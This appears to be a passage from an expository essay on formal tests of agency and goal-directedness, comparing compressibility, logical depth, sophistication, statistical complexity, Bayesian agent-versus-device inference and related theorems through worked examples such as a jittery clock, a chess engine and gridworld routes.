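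To measure goal-directedness, Biehl and Polani have the observer attribute the whole record to an agent's strategy, including the predictable stretches, because an agent might behave predictably to avoid detection. They argue that any directedness must show up as a pattern, and that any pattern makes the record more compressible. They therefore define apparent goal-directedness as the record's compressibility, l(S) − Z(S), which is its length in bits minus its length after gzip.

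This argument infers patterns from goals, but a test for goals has to infer goals from patterns, and things without goals can also produce patterns. A thrown ball follows a path that the equations of motion compress very well, so it scores high on apparent goal-directedness. Apparent action alone would be no better as a test, because a Brownian particle, whose movements the observer can't predict, would score high on it.

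Biehl and Polani therefore require both apparent actions and a pattern. This excludes the particle, because its record barely compresses, and the ball, because an observer who remembers its last position can predict its path. Their third example, a thief guessing the combination of a safe, meets both requirements. Each attempt starts from the same position and continues differently, which gives apparent actions, and the thief never repeats a combination, which is a pattern.

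The pattern is faint, though. Suppose the safe has 1,000 combinations and the thief tries them in random order without repeats. After 50 attempts, knowing that there are no repeats saves less than 2 bits out of about 500. After 500 attempts, it saves about 221 bits out of 4,983, or 4 percent. Gzip would miss even that, because it compresses by exploiting repeated strings and unequal letter frequencies, and avoiding repeats creates neither. A more methodical thief who tries 000, 001, 002 and so on produces a very compressible record, but anyone who remembers the last attempt can predict the next one, so the apparent actions disappear. The two conditions therefore conflict, and together they favour a somewhat organised thief over a thoroughly organised one.

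### A clock that passes the test

If the observer has the best possible memory, any partly predictable record meets both conditions, and many things without goals produce such records.

Suppose a clock ticks about once a second, but random jitter makes each interval 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 seconds with equal probability. An observer writes a 1 for every tenth of a second with a tick and a 0 for every one without, so a thousand ticks take up about 10,000 bits. An ideal code uses only log₂ 3, or 1.585, bits per tick to record which interval occurred, which saves more than 8,400 bits. No amount of memory removes the remaining uncertainty of about 0.16 bits per tenth of a second. The clock therefore has apparent actions and a lot of apparent goal-directedness, but it is obviously not an agent. Biehl and Polani set no threshold for apparent action, and a noisier clock would meet a higher threshold than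 this one does.

Even the Brownian particle passes the compressibility test if the observer records its positions instead of its movements. Suppose the particle hops one cell left or right at random around a ring of 1,024 cells. A list of its hops takes one bit per hop and can't be compressed. A list of its positions takes ten bits per position, but the next position is always one of two neighbours, so an ideal code saves nine of those ten bits. Biehl and Polani's conclusion that the particle has very low goal-directedness therefore holds only for the list of hops.

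An experiment with gzip shows the same problem. *Generating behavioral acts of predetermined apparent complexity* (Olifer, 2017) represents an agent's actions as strings of bits, with one bit for each actuator at each time step. Gzip shortened one set of records, in which four of the eight bits were random at every step and the other four were always 1, from 8,192 bits to an average of 4,159. By Biehl and Polani's formula, these records have about 4,000 bits of apparent goal-directedness, all of it due to the four constant bits. The random bits supply nearly four bits of apparent action per step. Olifer notes that adding channels with constant zero readings hardly changes the Kolmogorov complexity of a record. But the added zeros count in full towards l(S), so anyone can raise a system's score by recording more things that never change.

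### What gzip misses

Olifer also built records whose shortest descriptions have a roughly known length, so we can see how much longer gzip's compressed versions are. All lengths below are in bits.

| Record | Length | Shortest description, roughly | After gzip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bits | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,424 |
| All zeros | 8,192 | a few dozen | 280 |
| Four bits rotating in a cycle, four always 1 | 8,192 | a few dozen | 347 |
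| Random bits, shorter record | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,280 |
| 349 ones in random places, the rest zeros | 8,192 | 2,048 | 3,328 |
| 886 ones in random places, the rest zeros | 8,192 | 4,096 | 5,312 |

Some of the excess is fixed overhead, because gzip adds a checksum and other information to every file. This overhead makes the apparent goal-directedness of random bits slightly negative, and on a very short record it would cancel the reduction in length from even a perfect pattern. The error in the fifth row is more serious, because gzip needs 62 percent more bits than the ideal code. An animal that mostly sits still and moves now and then might produce a record like this one.

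Gzip does much worse with pseudo-random sequences, which, like the digits of π, look random but can be generated by a short program. If Olifer's random bits came from a standard software generator, as is usual in such work, a program far shorter than 8,192 bits could probably print them, so the first row of the table greatly understates gzip's error. Biehl and Polani say that an adversary's goal-directedness can escape detection only if the record is completely random. This is true for an observer with an ideal compressor, but an observer with gzip will also miss an adversary who follows a pseudo-random schedule. However, an ideal compressor would lead the observer to mistake the generator itself for an agent, because it would appear both unpredictable and highly compressible.

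A chess engine scores poorly on this test. Gzip has no model of the board, so it cannot use the fact that a move wins a rook. It can exploit little besides quirks of notation and repeated openings, so it compresses the engine's games about as poorly as the hops of the Brownian particle. The jittery clock scores higher than the engine, even though the result of the engine's game against a weak player is easy to predict.

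The record also depends on the system's surroundings. The robot that turns at walls makes irregular turns in a cluttered room and regular ones in an empty corridor, but it follows the same rule in both. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, avoids this problem by compressing the policy, written as a program, instead of the sequence of actions. That would give the robot the same short description in every room. But he starts with the programs, while Biehl and Polani's observer has only a single sequence of sensor values.

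### Logical depth

Raw compressibility is highest for a record that never changes. *Quantitative Complexity Measures* (2010) argues that a good measure of complexity should instead be low for easily described deterministic behaviour and easily described independent random events, and high where there are many strong interactions and consequential options. If purposeful behaviour lies between unchanging and random behaviour, such a measure might identify it without two separate conditions.

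The physicist Charles Bennett (not the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who proposed the unity condition) suggested measuring computing time. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) recounts that he first considered the running time of the shortest program that prints a string. But two programs of nearly the same length can have very different running times, and a tiny change can decide which is shorter, so he also took into account programs almost as short as the shortest. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he calls a string d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in less than time d is compressible by at least s bits. Explaining such a string as the product of a quick process therefore requires at least s bits of arbitrary assumptions.

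A deep string has a short description, but computing the string from it takes a long time. A record of perfect chess games is probably deep, unless some short program can find perfect moves much faster than by searching every continuation. A string of zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow because its shortest program simply contains the string and prints it.

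Logical depth seems closer to purpose than anything gzip can measure, because working out what to do takes computation, but it counts all computation, whatever it is for. Bennett illustrates it with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that update by a fixed rule. Depth grows steadily there from a simple starting state, though nothing in the automaton pursues a goal. He describes depth as internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history, and that history can belong to something other than the object being measured. Copying a deep string hardly changes its depth, so a recording of a perfect chess game is about as deep as the game. Bennett makes the same point about bacteria. One bacterium dropped into a sterile flask brings nearly all the depth with it, and the billions that grow from it add little. An obvious goal can also leave a shallow record, as when someone walks straight to the fridge.

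Depth is also hard to measure. Bennett notes that proving a string is deep takes exponential effort, and that it is never possible to prove a string is shallow. The measured depth can also depend heavily on the chosen significance level. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, construct a sequence of strings for which allowing one more bit of compressibility reduces the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) describes a practical substitute, timing how long a compressed file takes to decompress. With gzip this can reveal only very modest depth, since gzip unpacks any file in a time roughly proportional to its size.

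### Sophistication

Another way to exclude noise is to split the shortest description into a regular part and a random part, as the two-part codes of MDL do, and to count only the regular part. Its length is the string's sophistication. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) defines it using sets of strings. Let E be a set that contains x. One can describe x by describing E and then giving x's position in a list of its members, which takes log₂|E| bits. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(E) for which this description is within c bits of the shortest possible:

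soph(x) = min K(E), where x is in E and K(E) + log₂|E| ≤ K(x) + c.

A random string and a string of zeros both have low sophistication. For the random string, E can be the set of all strings of the same length, and for the string of zeros, it can be the set containing only that string. Both sets have short descriptions. For the jittery clock, E is the set of all records with 1,000 ticks whose intervals are 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 seconds. There are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ of these, so picking one out takes 1,585 bits, but describing the set takes only a few dozen. The clock's sophistication is therefore a few dozen bits, compared with a compressibility of more than 8,400.

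*Meaningful Information* relates sophistication to a curve that plots the length of the shortest two-part description against the maximum model length the observer allows. For the clock, the description stays at about 10,000 bits while the model is too short to state the rule about intervals, and drops to about 1,600 once the model is long enough. Sophistication is the model length at which the curve first reaches its lowest level, so it measures how many bits it takes to describe the regularity, not how many bits the regularity saves.

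Koppel's *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication* describes sophistication as formalising the "amount of planning" that went into a string, and proves that for infinite strings it is equivalent to a version of Bennett's depth. The mathematics does not require an agent, although the word "planning" suggests one. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the laws of gravity as an example of meaningful information, and by that standard all the meaningful information in the record of a falling stone is physics.

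A chess engine's record also has surprisingly low sophistication. Suppose the engine's play depends on a megabyte of weights, and that no shorter program would reproduce its games. The record's sophistication is still far below the eight million bits in the weights. To see why, let E be the set of all records that an engine of this design could produce with any weights. Describing E takes only a description of the design, and the particular weights help to pick out one record from the set. Almost everything the engine has learned about winning therefore counts as random. If a short training program can regenerate the weights, the whole record has a short description, and its sophistication is low for that reason.

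This is one instance of a general difficulty. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that many complex objects lose their complexity under this definition because it puts no limit on computing time. Highly sophisticated strings exist, but nobody can prove that any particular string is one of them. A test for agents based on high sophistication would therefore be of little use, because an observer could never prove a positive result.

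### Statistical complexity

Computational mechanics, a theory of pattern in random processes, offers a measure that one can often calculate. It groups past histories together whenever they lead to the same probabilities for everything that might happen afterwards. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) calls each such group a causal state. The causal states and the transitions between them form a model called the ε-machine, which *Computational Mechanics* (1999) proves to be the smallest model that predicts as accurately as possible. If p(σ) is the long-run probability of being in causal state σ, the statistical complexity is the entropy of the states:

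C = −Σ p(σ) log₂ p(σ).

This is the average amount of information an observer must track to predict as well as possible. If the memory of Biehl and Polani's observer holds the current causal state, the only apparent actions left are those that no memory of the record could remove.

Fair coin tosses have one causal state, because past tosses don't help predict future ones, so their statistical complexity is zero. A constant record also has one state and a complexity of zero. The record ABACABAC… has four equally common states, one for each place in the cycle, and a complexity of 2 bits. The jittery clock's state depends on the time since the last tick, which gives eleven states and a complexity of about 3.4 bits. The following table compares the same processes by all these quantities, assuming ideal memory and ideal codes.

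| Record | Apparent action per step | Share of the record saved | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol repeated | 0 | nearly all | 0 |
| ABACABAC… | 0 | nearly all | 2 bits |
| Jittery clock | 0.16 bits | 84% | 3.4 bits |
| Particle on a ring, positions | 1 bit | 90% | 10 bits |
| Particle on a ring, hops | 1 bit | none | 0 |
| Four random actuators, four stuck | 4 bits | 50% | 0 |

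Stuck actuators do not score high on statistical complexity. But the particle scores highest when the observer records its positions, because predicting the next position requires knowing the present one. The measure tracks how much the past matters for predicting the future, and the past can matter because a system has a goal or merely because it has a position.

Sources differ on how statistical complexity treats order. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016), which credits the measure to Crutchfield and Young, says that very regular objects score low. *Measuring complexity* (2019) points out that a longer repeating cycle needs more causal states and so scores higher. The second description is more accurate for anything with a long repeating cycle. For example, a robot that endlessly follows a fixed patrol of 1,024 distinct steps has a statistical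 complexity of 10 bits, even though a clockwork drum could control it.

Very small differences in behaviour can also change the measured complexity too much, which *Towards Quantifying Complexity with Quantum Mechanics* (2014) presents as puzzling. For example, a toy might face left or right and turn round at each step with probability p. If p is exactly 0.5, its present direction doesn't help predict the next one, and the complexity is zero. If p is 0.51, the direction helps a little, so there are two causal states and the complexity jumps to one bit. An observer would need roughly 10,000 steps to tell the two toys apart with any confidence.

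Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025) apply computational mechanics to agents in *Agentic Information Theory*. They study the information that agents with memory generate as they move through structured environments and interpret what they sense. They specify the agent in advance, so the theory describes its behaviour without first having to identify it.

### Rules that change with use

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, a January 2026 preprint by Kagan, Earp and colleagues, ranks systems by whether they have memory and whether their way of responding changes over time. It makes the more limited claim that the highest rank is necessary for agency but not sufficient.

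They think that definitions based on behaviour alone are circular, because behaviour becomes both the only evidence of agency and what agency means. Behaviour can also mislead, since the best poker player at the table may lose through bad luck, and two systems can behave alike for quite different internal reasons. They also reject the idea, which Biehl and Polani took as their starting point, that agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, because agency would then no longer be an objective property of the system.

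The hierarchy has three classes, where I is the input, R the response and ε random noise:

- Class I systems react without memory: R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t). The factor α may drift over time but does not depend on the input.
- Class II systems put the input through a fixed transformation T, which may involve memory: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t).
- Class III systems change their transformation according to their own responses: Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, with Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ).

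Kagan and colleagues simulate one system of each class. The Class I example is a "thermostatic switch" that alternates between two fixed levels of amplification. The Class II example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. The Class III example is a memristor with an added mechanism that slowly adjusts the strength and baseline of its input according to averages of its recent activity.

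They then feed each system a repeating signal and plot the output against the input. The switch gives no loop, because its output depends only on the present input and the current setting. Both memristors trace a loop, which is a sign of memory. The plain memristor keeps retracing the same loop, while the adaptive memristor's loop gradually shifts. In another test they sweep the input from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and fit a straight line to the input and output in each four-second window. The slope stays constant for the switch, settles to a constant for the plain memristor, and rises clearly after about 30 seconds for the adaptive one. Finally, they measure how far the output lags behind the input each time the signal changes sign. The lag is zero for the switch, small and steady for the plain memristor, and slowly growing for the adaptive one.

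The tests separate the three simulations, but they use only inputs and outputs, the kind of evidence the preprint calls inadequate. They also detect drift without showing where it comes from. The definition of Class I allows amplification to drift for outside reasons, and an ageing sensor would also produce a changing slope.

The thermostat has no settled place in the hierarchy. Kagan and colleagues list classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, though a bang-bang controller is one that switches fully on or fully off. They describe Class I as systems whose input one could recover from the output, apart from noise, but one cannot recover a room's temperature from the fact that the heating is on. In their simulation, an external timer flips the switch regardless of the input, so the device does not regulate anything.

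The line between Class II and Class III also depends on how one describes the system. Kagan and colleagues place the plain memristor in Class II because its resistance changes according to a fixed law, but the adaptive memristor's adjustments follow a fixed law too. If one counts its adjustable strength and baseline as part of its memory, the device is a Class II system with a larger memory. The same redescription works for any system that fits the Class III equations, since G itself never changes. One of the two adjustments works like a thermostat, raising the baseline when the device's average internal state falls below a target and lowering it when the average is above.

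A chess engine with fixed weights does not reach Class III, because it always uses the same rule to choose a move from a position. If the condition is necessary for agency, the engine is not an agent, however well it plays, while the adaptive memristor remains a candidate. Kagan and colleagues could accept this, because they regard adaptivity as a minimal expression of agency. Anyone who thinks that playing to win is enough for agency would see the engine as a counterexample to the condition.

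## Comparing a goal description with a mechanism description

Gzip can barely compress a chess engine's games because it doesn't use the fact that the moves are chosen to win. Orseau and colleagues propose an observer that does take goals into account. It calculates how probable the behaviour would be if the system were pursuing one of many possible goals, and how probable it would be if the system were one of many possible mechanisms. The observer then uses Bayes's rule to turn these two figures into a probability that the system is an agent. Orseau and colleagues call this probability subjective because it depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge.

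### Working back from actions to goals

The goal half of the calculation builds on research into how people read each other's intentions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, assume that agents tend to act rationally to achieve their goals within the limits of their surroundings. Given a goal, a planner can then work out which actions are likely, and Bayes's rule reverses the inference:

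P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with its charger at one end and a door at the other, and steps towards its goal nine times out of ten. If both goals are equally likely at first, three steps towards the charger make it 9³, or 729, times as likely as the door to be the goal. An observer who infers the goal can also predict what the robot will do if someone moves the charger, which a list of its past steps would not show. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes a general model of this kind for how people understand actions.

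Machine-learning researchers use a similar method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for the behaviour that maximises it.

Both methods assume that the system has a goal. Given a falling stone, they would still return the best-fitting goal. Baker and colleagues suggested extending their framework to infer whether something is an intentional agent at all, and Orseau and colleagues take up this question.

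### Two mixtures

Orseau and colleagues define a device as a function d that gives a probability for each possible output after any history of inputs and outputs. The observer doesn't know which device the system might be, so the observer averages over a whole set of them, with weights that add up to 1. For a sequence of outputs y and a sequence of inputs x,

M_d(y|x) = Σ w_d · d(y|x).

For agents, the observer starts with a set of utility functions. A planner finds the best actions for each utility function u. The observer doesn't know the agent's error rate ε either, so Orseau and colleagues average over every value from 0 to 1. If there are A possible actions, exactly one is best at each step, and the system chose it k times out of T, the average comes to

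π_u(y|x) = 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, k) × 1/(A − 1)^(T−k),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. When several actions tie for best, the agent picks among them at random, which lowers the probability further.

Suppose a system makes 20 moves, each in one of four directions. If all 20 are the best moves for some goal, the formula gives the sequence a probability of 1 in 21, whereas blind guessing gives it about 1 in a trillion. If only five are the best moves, as expected by chance, the formula gives about 1 in 4.7 trillion, so a goal that doesn't help predict the moves does slightly worse than blind guessing.

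Averaging over goals gives the agent mixture, M_g(y|x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y|x). Orseau and colleagues then assume that the system is equally likely to be an agent or a device, so by Bayes's rule

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They discuss Dennett's examples only informally. They reject "wanting to reach the ground" as a goal for the stone, but physicists can also derive its parabola by finding the path between two points that minimises a quantity called the action, and an observer could treat minimising the action as the stone's goal. That goal predicts the whole curve, but only if the observer specifies in advance where and when the stone lands. Newton's laws predict both from how someone released the stone, so the mechanism still seems the better explanation.

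Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as "on the knife edge" because its goal description and mechanism description are of "comparable simplicity". With equal priors, its probability of being an agent would stay near one half.

For AlphaGo, they consider only the policy network, which can play go well without searching ahead. They think it strongly invites the intentional stance, even though it only reacts to the position on the board. On this account, a system can be an agent without planning itself, because the planning takes place in the observer's calculation.

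### Six routes through a grid

To test the formulas, Orseau and colleagues built a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter chooses a sequence of moves for a triangle, which can go up, down, left or right. Each balloon is a possible goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 everywhere else.

A device in this world reacts to its last move and to the cell in front of it, which may be a wall, empty or one of the four balloons. This gives 24 contexts and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible tables of responses. The observer learns the table as it watches the device. The first time a context comes up, the observer gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the device then makes the same move on n visits in a row, the probability of that move rises to (n + 1)/(n + 4). A loop of four moves repeated six times uses four contexts, each visited six times. The observer's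 predictions for each context multiply to 1/84, so the full sequence of 24 moves has a probability of 1/84⁴.

Orseau and colleagues report the negative natural logarithm of each probability, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A lower figure means a better prediction. For the loop, the figure is 4 × ln 84, or 17.7 nats, close to the 18.01 they report for 25 steps of running in circles. A gap of g nats between the two mixtures gives odds of e^g to 1.

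| Route | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Slow route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Turning at walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Switching goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
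| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

The odds here follow from the likelihoods in the other columns. For turning at walls, the posterior that Orseau and colleagues report implies a gap of 17.24 nats instead of 25.46, which would still favour a device by about 30 million to 1.

The agent hypothesis does better on the slow route than on the straight one, although the triangle took 66 steps when 36 were enough. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the detours. The straight route was easier to explain without a goal, because a device that mostly keeps moving in the same direction predicts much of it.

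On the fifth route, the triangle seems to head for one balloon, then turns towards the green one before reaching the first. Baker and colleagues had observed that people often change goals halfway like this, so Orseau and colleagues let the agent switch goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Without that allowance, the agent mixture scores 92.14 nats and the odds become a trillion to 1 in favour of a device. Changing the assumption about how often agents switch goals is therefore enough to reverse the verdict on the same route.

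### No option for "neither"

The test has no category for random behaviour. Orseau and colleagues say that such behaviour is difficult to explain as either a device or an agent, but the formula divides all the probability between the two. It gives the random moves a 92 percent probability of coming from a device. Guessing uniformly at each of the 100 steps would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats, which is better than both mixtures. If "neither" were added as a third hypothesis, with equal priors for all three, it would get about 95 percent. A Brownian particle moving around the same grid would presumably get similar results.

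In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) note that Orseau and colleagues tried their method only in small gridworlds. Xu and Rivera use random policies instead of devices as the baseline. They ask how much more likely the observed policy is to come from drawing a reward function at random and choosing a nearly optimal policy for it than from drawing a policy at random. To estimate this ratio, they generated 10,000 environments with ten states and four actions each. They computed optimal policies for half of them, assigned random policies to the rest, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The most useful clue was whether a policy got stuck repeating an action that left it in the same state, which happened less often in policies the classifier rated as goal-directed. A random baseline adds the missing option that a policy is neither an agent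 nor a device, but it leaves out mechanisms, so it can't show when a simple rule explains behaviour better than a goal does.

The two hypotheses in the grid experiments also use unequal information. To predict what an agent would do, the observer uses a planner with the full map and the triangle's exact position, while a device reacts only to one cell and its last move. The agent hypothesis is not penalised for using the map or the planning. A device with the same map and the rule "take the shortest route to the magenta balloon" would predict the straight route just as well as the goal does, but none of the 280 trillion tables can express that rule.

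The set of goals is narrow too. The only possible goals were four balloons, so circling was almost bound to count as the behaviour of a device. If the observer added a goal that rewards each turn in the circle, the agent mixture would predict circling too. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that one may be tempted to say the wall-turner "wants to avoid walls", but they don't include that goal in the mixture. It would probably have predicted the wall-turner's moves less well than the rule anyway, because in most positions several moves avoid the walls equally well, while the rule picks out a single move.

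The agent model also gives every mistake the same probability, so in chess it would treat a slightly inferior move as no more likely than one that throws away the queen. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead derives its model of imperfect behaviour from the principle of maximum entropy. Other agents may vary their behaviour because variety is part of their goal. Kagan and colleagues cite agents that seek as wide a range of actions and states as possible and can still perform as well as agents that maximise a reward. If the observer's list of goals doesn't include variety, the formula counts much of what these agents do as error.

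### A planner inside a device

Orseau and colleagues used the 24-context devices in their experiment for convenience. In principle, they would include every device that a program can compute, giving a program of ℓ bits Solomonoff's weight of 2^−ℓ.

But some of these programs are interpreters for agents. Such a program contains a planner, reads the description of a goal and outputs the actions that an agent with that goal would take. If the interpreter takes c bits, an agent whose goal takes ℓ bits is also a device with a description of c + ℓ bits. Its weight as a device is 2^−c times its weight as an agent. Adding up all the goals gives

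M_d ≥ 2^−c · M_g,

so the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1, however long the observer watches.

For short records this may not matter much. The largest gap in the grid experiments was 34 nats, or about 49 bits, and a planner would probably take more than that to write down. For long records, the limit changes what a high probability of "agent" means. Suppose a chess engine plays nearly perfectly for thousands of games. The observer's best device hypothesis is eventually a planner that aims to win, and the best agent hypothesis is the goal of winning, with the planner already supplied. The two predict exactly the same moves, so the agent hypothesis leads only by the c bits that describe the planner, which the observer counts only for the device. On a reference machine with a built-in instruction for planning, c would be a few bits, and no record could make the engine much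 more likely to be an agent than a device.

Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening this limit with a speed prior, which also penalises a device for the computing time it needs. Suppose each doubling of running time counts as one extra bit. With 30 legal moves in each position, a device that searches every continuation has to examine 30 times as many positions for each further move it looks ahead, which adds about 4.9 bits. The penalty for containing a planner therefore grows with the depth of the search instead of staying constant.

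The agent's advantage may now be too large, because planning still carries no penalty. Orseau and colleagues point out that if any device can be represented as an agent, everything may look like an agent. As a possible remedy, they propose giving a goal with an ℓ-bit description a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. They don't argue for the factor of two, though it can change the result greatly. If the thermostat's rule and its goal each take 20 bits, the original weights make agent and device equally likely. The new weights make the device 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as the agent, ignoring the small penalty for its running time, even though the thermostat's behaviour hasn't changed.

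### A goal for every deterministic system

Every device that never acts at random can be represented as an agent, so the condition in that warning holds for all such devices. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) explain this result in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* and prove it in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). They ask when a system behaves as if it were an agent, which they call "as-if" agency, and leave open whether a true agent needs anything more. They assume that the observer knows the system's whole policy, including how it would respond to inputs it has never received, so their result doesn't depend on having too short a record of its behaviour.

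The observer imagines an environment for the system to act in. It sends the system sensor values and, at each step, may also produce a success, which the system cannot see. The system's supposed aim is to maximise the chance of at least one success. McGregor and colleagues call such an environment a teleo-environment. It represents what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings and wants, and it need not resemble the system's real surroundings. The observer may attribute it to the system if no other policy would have a better chance of success there than the system's own.

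Any system meets this condition in an environment where success never happens, because no policy does better than any other. McGregor and colleagues therefore also consider the stricter condition that the system's policy is the only best one. They prove that a policy can meet it if and only if the policy is deterministic.

They show that every deterministic policy can meet it by constructing an environment that sends random sensor values and gives a three-in-four chance of success at every step, as long as the system follows the policy exactly. After a single deviation, success is permanently impossible. A system that follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually, since the chance of n failures in a row is (1/4)ⁿ. A system that deviates with its first action can succeed only at the first step, so it fails a quarter of the time.

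A random policy cannot meet the condition because it is never the only best policy. It is a mixture of other policies, so its chance of success is the average of theirs, and at least one of them must do at least as well as that average.

By this standard, the falling stone, the thermostat, the robot that turns at walls and a deterministic chess engine all have a goal that singles out their behaviour, but the Brownian particle does not. The condition separates deterministic systems from random ones rather than agents from devices. McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to tests like that of Orseau and colleagues.

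Even excluding the particle depends on assuming unlimited memory. McGregor and colleagues adapt a known puzzle about an absent-minded driver on a motorway with identical exits. The driver wants to leave at the second exit but can't remember passing the first. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. The only optimal policy without memory is therefore to toss a fair coin at every exit. A particle that hops left or right at random follows the same policy, so an observer could attribute the driver's goal to it.

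I think the theorem does less damage to Orseau and colleagues than it might seem to.

The environment in their proof contains a complete copy of the policy, so describing it takes roughly as many bits as describing the device, plus the bits for the success signal and the punishment. A prior that favours short descriptions would rank this artificial goal below the device. But the theorem shows that the existence of a fitting goal is not in itself evidence of agency, so identifying an agent depends entirely on the prior. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework cannot rank one attribution above another. They doubt that it is ever useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by attributing to it the belief that it must act exactly as it does, and suspect that a ranking might come from the study of agents with limited resources.

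McGregor and colleagues show that requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly as the system receives new information does not rule out any artificial goals when memory is unlimited. If a teleo-environment fits a system now, an updated version of it will fit the system at the next step. The update, which they call value-laden filtering, follows Bayes's rule but also requires the system to assume it has not yet succeeded.

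For example, suppose a system gains nothing from a second success. Its first step succeeds nine times out of ten and leads to room X, where only action A brings another success. If the first step fails, the system enters room Y, where only action B brings success. The system can't tell the rooms apart. An observer who updates in the ordinary way gives room X a probability of 90 percent and predicts A. The best policy is to take B, because B helps in the one case where the first step failed. The beliefs the observer should attribute to the system therefore depend on its goal. The absent-minded driver is an exception to the theorem, because no attribution that updates in this way fits a driver without memory.

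### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) accept that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer, and argue that any science of agency must do the same. They start from four conditions that philosophers have proposed for agency. The system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer can check each condition only after making a choice that the system does not settle. They call the set of four choices a reference frame.

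For the boundary, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. Whether it is adaptive depends on which changes count as adaptation. A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change. The same ambiguity made it hard to say which of Kagan and colleagues' classes a memristor belongs to.

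Abel and colleagues argue that even a broken device or a rock behaves in a way that fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that gives zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no action is worse than another. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful goals, and Abel and colleagues consider the choice of principle arbitrary.

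Orseau and colleagues' formula handles the zero reward quite well. That reward makes all four moves equally good at every step, so it predicts no better than guessing, and a goal that predicts the moves soon scores higher. The formula has more trouble with the broken thermostat, whose goal predicts every output perfectly. The rule "always output 20" does too, and the two descriptions are about equally short, so the observer could easily favour either one, as with a working thermostat.

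Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of reference frames and a proof of their claim to future work. Without these, it is hard to say how much the dependence on a frame matters. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting it between frames, so observers in different frames can agree on the facts. Orseau and colleagues' test has such a rule for one of the observer's choices, the starting odds on "agent". Two observers who consider the same goals and devices, with the same weights within each mixture, multiply their starting odds by the same ratio, M_g/M_d, so each can easily work out the other's answer. There is no equally simple conversion between observers who consider different goals.

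Observers may also divide up goals differently. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives the example of winning a tennis match and winning it within a certain number of minutes. A quick win fits both goals. The paper concludes that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system.

Observers who use Solomonoff's weights with different reference machines will come to expect the same moves from a chess engine, but they may never agree on how likely it is to be an agent. More evidence usually brings Bayesian observers into agreement, because the data eventually outweigh their starting assumptions. It need not do so here, because each observer's odds have an upper limit that depends on how many bits it takes to describe a planner in that observer's language.

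## Measuring how well a goal predicts the actions

Orseau and colleagues compare goals with mechanisms, so their answer depends on the language used to describe both. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* uses only goals, and scores a goal by how much better than uniform guessing the goal predicts a system's actions. This score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), follows Dennett's idea that attributing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour. MEG is numerical, so it can describe a system as more or less goal-directed.

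### A mouse that finds the cheese four times in five

A mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes there 80 percent of the time. The goal being tested assigns a utility of 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it.

MEG allows for every level of success, from always getting the cheese to never getting it, because if the observer assumed that the mouse always does what is best for its goal, one mistake would rule that goal out. For each level, the observer takes the most random policy that achieves it on average, which assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. The observer then keeps the policy that best predicts the real mouse.

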